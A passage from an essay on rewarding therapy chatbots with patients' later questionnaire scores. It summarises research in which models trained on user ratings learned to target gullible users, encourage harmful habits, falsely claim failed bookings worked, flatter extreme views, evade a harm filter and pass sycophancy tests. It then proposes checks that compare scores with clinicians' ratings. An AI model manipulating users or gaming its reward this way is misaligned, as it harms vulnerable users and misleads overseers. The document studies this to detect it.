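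A more practical approach is to look for changes outside the questionnaire. If a user thinks differently about her tiredness and starts swimming again, the new judgement has helped her. There is little reason to count a changed answer as treatment if nothing else has changed.

### What a model learned from simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that started much of this discussion, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and had it talk to other language models, which played users and rated its replies. In each round, they trained the model towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, then collected new conversations.

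In the therapy setting, a user described a problem such as drinking, gambling or an urge to steal, and the model replied once. The model's input included a profile with the user's history and character traits. The researchers also tried three other settings. In the first experiments, every user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour.

| Setting | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Therapy | To encourage harmful habits when users wanted encouragement |
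| Travel and other bookings | To say that a failed booking had worked, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | To agree with the user, however extreme the view |

The original model behaved well apart from some bad advice on risky choices, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. Versions of Google's Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

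Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a more realistic mix of users, only some of whom were "gameable", meaning they could be led to reward harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their profiles and encourage their harmful habits, while it gave everyone else suitable advice. The profiles described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed those descriptions.

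The remedies worked only partly. The researchers first mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, but this did little to reduce the harm. They then had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the therapy setting the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking. This is harder to detect because questioning whether someone really wants to visit New York in bad weather can look like ordinary advice.

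Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language also missed most of the change. Models trained in this way often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. Extra safety training improved some models' scores on these tests without making them behave much better in the therapy setting.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason privately before it replied. It nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This is weak evidence of the model's intent, because the training hadn't included such reasoning and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. But it suggests that developers shouldn't be reassured by a chatbot's caring explanations.

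Unlike training on PHQ-9 scores collected weeks later, the experiment used immediate ratings from simulated users, and the conversations in these four settings lasted one or two turns. The researchers had designed some of the users to reward bad advice, so the results can't show how common such users are. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than the shorter runs. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation over longer periods more effective, but they haven't demonstrated this.

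Giving the questionnaire in week six would also remove some of the reward for telling users what they want to hear, because a user who welcomes permission to keep drinking may be more depressed by then. But at any delay, the model could still raise its reward by persuading suggestible users to fill in the form differently.

### What later studies add

Most of the evidence from real people comes from other tasks. Williams and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. The questions were about facts and computer code, and the evaluators didn't report their own moods.

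*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative techniques, and separately whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. Developers of therapy chatbots also need to measure these separately, because a chatbot could shift questionnaire answers without using any technique a reviewer would recognise, or use an obvious technique that has no effect. The study didn't train models on participants' later reports.

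*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios across six kinds of task. The models' rankings by how often they manipulated had an average correlation of only 0.055 between tasks, so a model's good behaviour in a negotiation is almost no guide to its behaviour in other tasks. The causes also differed. Instructions and incentives mattered most when models could gain by misrepresenting what they would do later, while task difficulty mattered most when they could gain by misrepresenting a fact. A developer who wants to know whether a therapy chatbot shifts PHQ-9 answers will probably have to test for that directly.

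### Is the reward too weak to teach manipulation?

A sceptic could answer that one noisy score after six weeks can hardly teach a model anything, including how to manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system may fail to act on an incentive because of limited data, too little training or low capacity. If it takes 12 million follow-ups to detect the effect of an average reply on symptoms, it takes as many to detect an equally small effect on how people report them.

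But a remark that changes how users answer may affect scores more than good therapy does. Good therapy depends on fitting the question to the person, so a question that helps one user may do nothing for another. A remark about what counts as a bad day could change nearly everyone's answers. The invented numbers below show how much this could matter.

| Habit | Users affected | Fall in their scores | Average fall | Completed follow-ups per policy |
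|---|---|---|---|---|
| A helpful question | 30% | 1 point | 0.3 | 4,200 |
| A remark that shifts answers | 80% | 1 point | 0.8 | 590 |

In this example, the program needs about seven times as many users to detect the better habit. The remark would also be easy to find. It is harmless, so a chatbot with safety training will sometimes make it anyway, and making it more often changes the chatbot's original policy only slightly.

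Gaming could be even easier if the program targeted susceptible users. Suppose some way of talking would lead 2% of users to lower their answers by six points. The average reward across all users would rise by only 0.12 points, which takes about 26,000 follow-ups per policy to detect. Detecting the six-point difference among the susceptible users alone takes about 11 follow-ups per policy, and a group of about 550 users would include that many. The program would still have to discover who the susceptible users are, and profiles of real people may offer fewer clues than those in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

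The sceptic's argument also gives little support to anyone who wants to train on symptom change. Larger samples, better value models and choices that apply to a whole course of therapy would make it easier to learn what relieves depression, but also what shifts answers without relieving it. It is still unknown how far a chatbot can shift PHQ-9 answers without affecting symptoms. If it can shift them by only a tenth of a point, good therapy would be the easier way to earn reward.

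### How much answers shift in ordinary treatment

Research on human therapy and online courses shows how much the meaning of answers changes when no program is being trained to change it. Verdam and colleagues reanalysed four trials of psychological treatment, combining two insomnia trials into one dataset. They estimated each treated group's improvement twice, once assuming that answers kept their meaning and once allowing for a change in meaning, called response shift.

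| Treatment | Improvement if meaning is constant | Improvement allowing for response shift |
|---|---|---|
| Online CBT for insomnia | 1.92 | 1.75 |
| Group therapy for cancer survivors | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Online CBT for depression in people with diabetes | 1.51 | 1.58 |

The figures are in standard deviations. The largest correction removed about 9% of the improvement in insomnia, because treated patients had become more willing to give a low score for difficulty staying asleep. On a six-point fall in PHQ-9 score, that would be about half a point, which is trivial for one patient but as large as the difference a developer might hope to find between two versions of a chatbot. The treated groups were small, included only people who had completed enough sessions, and weren't assessed with the PHQ-9.

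Response shift can also hide real improvement, as it did slightly in the diabetes trial. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* (Bulteau, Sauvaget and colleagues, 2019) discusses a trial of 155 people in which patients seemed to become more aware of their symptoms during treatment. Afterwards, the patients reported more depression than they would have by their earlier standards, and the shift was larger with psychotherapy than with medication. A study of 1,025 adult inpatients also found that scores understated improvement, while a study of 320 adolescents found the opposite. If therapy makes people more honest or observant about their moods, a reward based on scores would penalize that therapy.

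Researchers mostly test whether the items on the questionnaires in the proposed reward keep the same relationship to one another and to the underlying condition. For example, equally depressed people should give similar answers about sleep whether they are asked before or after treatment. *Factor structure and measurement invariance across various demographic groups and over time* reports that the PHQ-9 kept its structure over three months of treatment in Spanish primary care. *Measurement Invariant but Non-Normal Treatment Responses in Guided Internet Psychotherapies* (Rosenström, Ritola and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about the GAD-7 among 2,218 patients in online therapy for anxiety.

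*Longitudinal measurement invariance of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample* (Moehring, Guertler and colleagues, 2021) is less reassuring. The study followed 588 patients who had depressive symptoms at the start. The PHQ-8 items measured depression consistently across the later assessments, but not between the starting assessment and the later ones. Patients may have come to see their symptoms differently, but they also filled in the first form on a tablet and answered later ones by telephone, and the period covered changed from the past 12 months to the past two or six. Average scores fell by about 3.4 points in six months in both the treated and the control group, and the change of method may account for some of that. A developer should therefore keep the wording, device and time window the same throughout.

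A perfect result on these statistical tests wouldn't rule out feedback gaming. The tests can detect a change that affects the sleep item differently from the others, but if a chatbot persuaded users to lower all their answers in the same pattern as real recovery, the analysis would show less depression.

### What clinicians see

Comparing patients' answers with clinicians' ratings is a more independent check. *Self-reports vs clinician ratings of efficacies of psychotherapies for depression* (Miguel, Harrer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 91 trials, with 7,250 participants, that used both. Therapy's benefit over control groups was 0.75 standard deviations by patients' reports and 0.87 by clinicians' ratings. The gap was about the same, 0.10, when the clinicians didn't know who had received therapy. There was no gap in trials with general groups of adults.

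Patients in ordinary trials don't seem to exaggerate their improvement, which supports using questionnaires to test a chatbot. It is weaker support for using them as a reward, because no program had trained the therapists in those trials to lower the scores.

Individual patients' ratings of their depression often disagree with clinicians' ratings, especially at the start. In *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment*, Keller, Holtmann and colleagues (2025) followed 224 adolescents in hospital. The correlation between their scores on the BDI-II, a 21-item depression questionnaire, and ratings by clinicians who didn't know their treatment group rose from 0.40 at first to 0.72 four weeks later. Keller and colleagues suspect a response shift, in which the adolescents came to see their symptoms as parts of one condition. The first correlation may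 also have been low partly because everyone had to be fairly depressed to enter the study, and correlations tend to be lower when scores are close together.

Some disagreement between patients' and clinicians' ratings also comes from the illness itself. *Clinical research challenges posed by difficult-to-treat depression* notes that people with chronic depression are often slower to recognise their own improvement than the clinicians who see them regularly. A difference between the two ratings at a single point in treatment therefore doesn't prove that anyone has influenced the patient's answers.

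### A test with measures outside the reward

A developer can look for feedback gaming by training a chatbot on the PHQ-9 and saving copies at several stages. New users then receive one of the copies at random. After six weeks, they fill in the PHQ-9 and talk to a clinician who doesn't know which copy they used. The developer compares the benefit on the two measures, as in this invented example, again in standard deviations:

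| Copy of the chatbot | Benefit on the PHQ-9 | Benefit in the interview | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on scores | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| Halfway through | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| End of training | 0.60 | 0.43 | +0.17 |

In the first half of training, PHQ-9 scores and clinicians' ratings both improve, so the chatbot has probably become better at relieving depression. In the second half, the PHQ-9 benefit grows by another 0.2 standard deviations, or about 1.2 points, but clinicians see no further change. The gap between the two measures is now in the opposite direction from the one Miguel and colleagues found in ordinary trials.

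The test is affordable. If the two measures have a correlation of 0.72, as in the study by Keller and colleagues, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

√(2 × (1 − 0.72)) = 0.75.

Detecting a 0.2 increase in the gap then takes about 220 users per copy, and detecting a 0.1 increase takes about 880. Training may need many thousands of completed forms, so the interviews would be a modest addition.

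Interviews alone aren't enough, because clinicians also depend on what users tell them. Someone who has learned to call exhaustion normal may do the same in an interview. It helps to measure daily functioning too, for example with the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which English therapy services already use. It measures how far a person's problems interfere with work, running a home, leisure and relationships. Users fill it in themselves, so a developer would ideally add a measure that doesn't depend on their judgement, such as days absent from work.

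A symptom questionnaire that isn't used as a reward can help to identify why scores fell. If patients' PHQ-9 scores fall because they now understand the answer "several days" differently, their BDI-II scores should fall less, because the BDI-II's answer options differ from item to item. A wish to please the chatbot would probably lower both scores. The developer must not train on the unrewarded questionnaires or use them repeatedly to choose between copies of the model.

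Averages could miss a small group of susceptible users. If 2% of users lowered their PHQ-9 answers by six points, the average gap would grow by only 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 20,000 users per copy. The developer could instead reserve some interviews for the users of each copy whose PHQ-9 scores fell the most. Part of their improvement will be due to chance, so this group will show a gap even with the untrained chatbot, and the warning sign is a gap that widens from one copy to the next.
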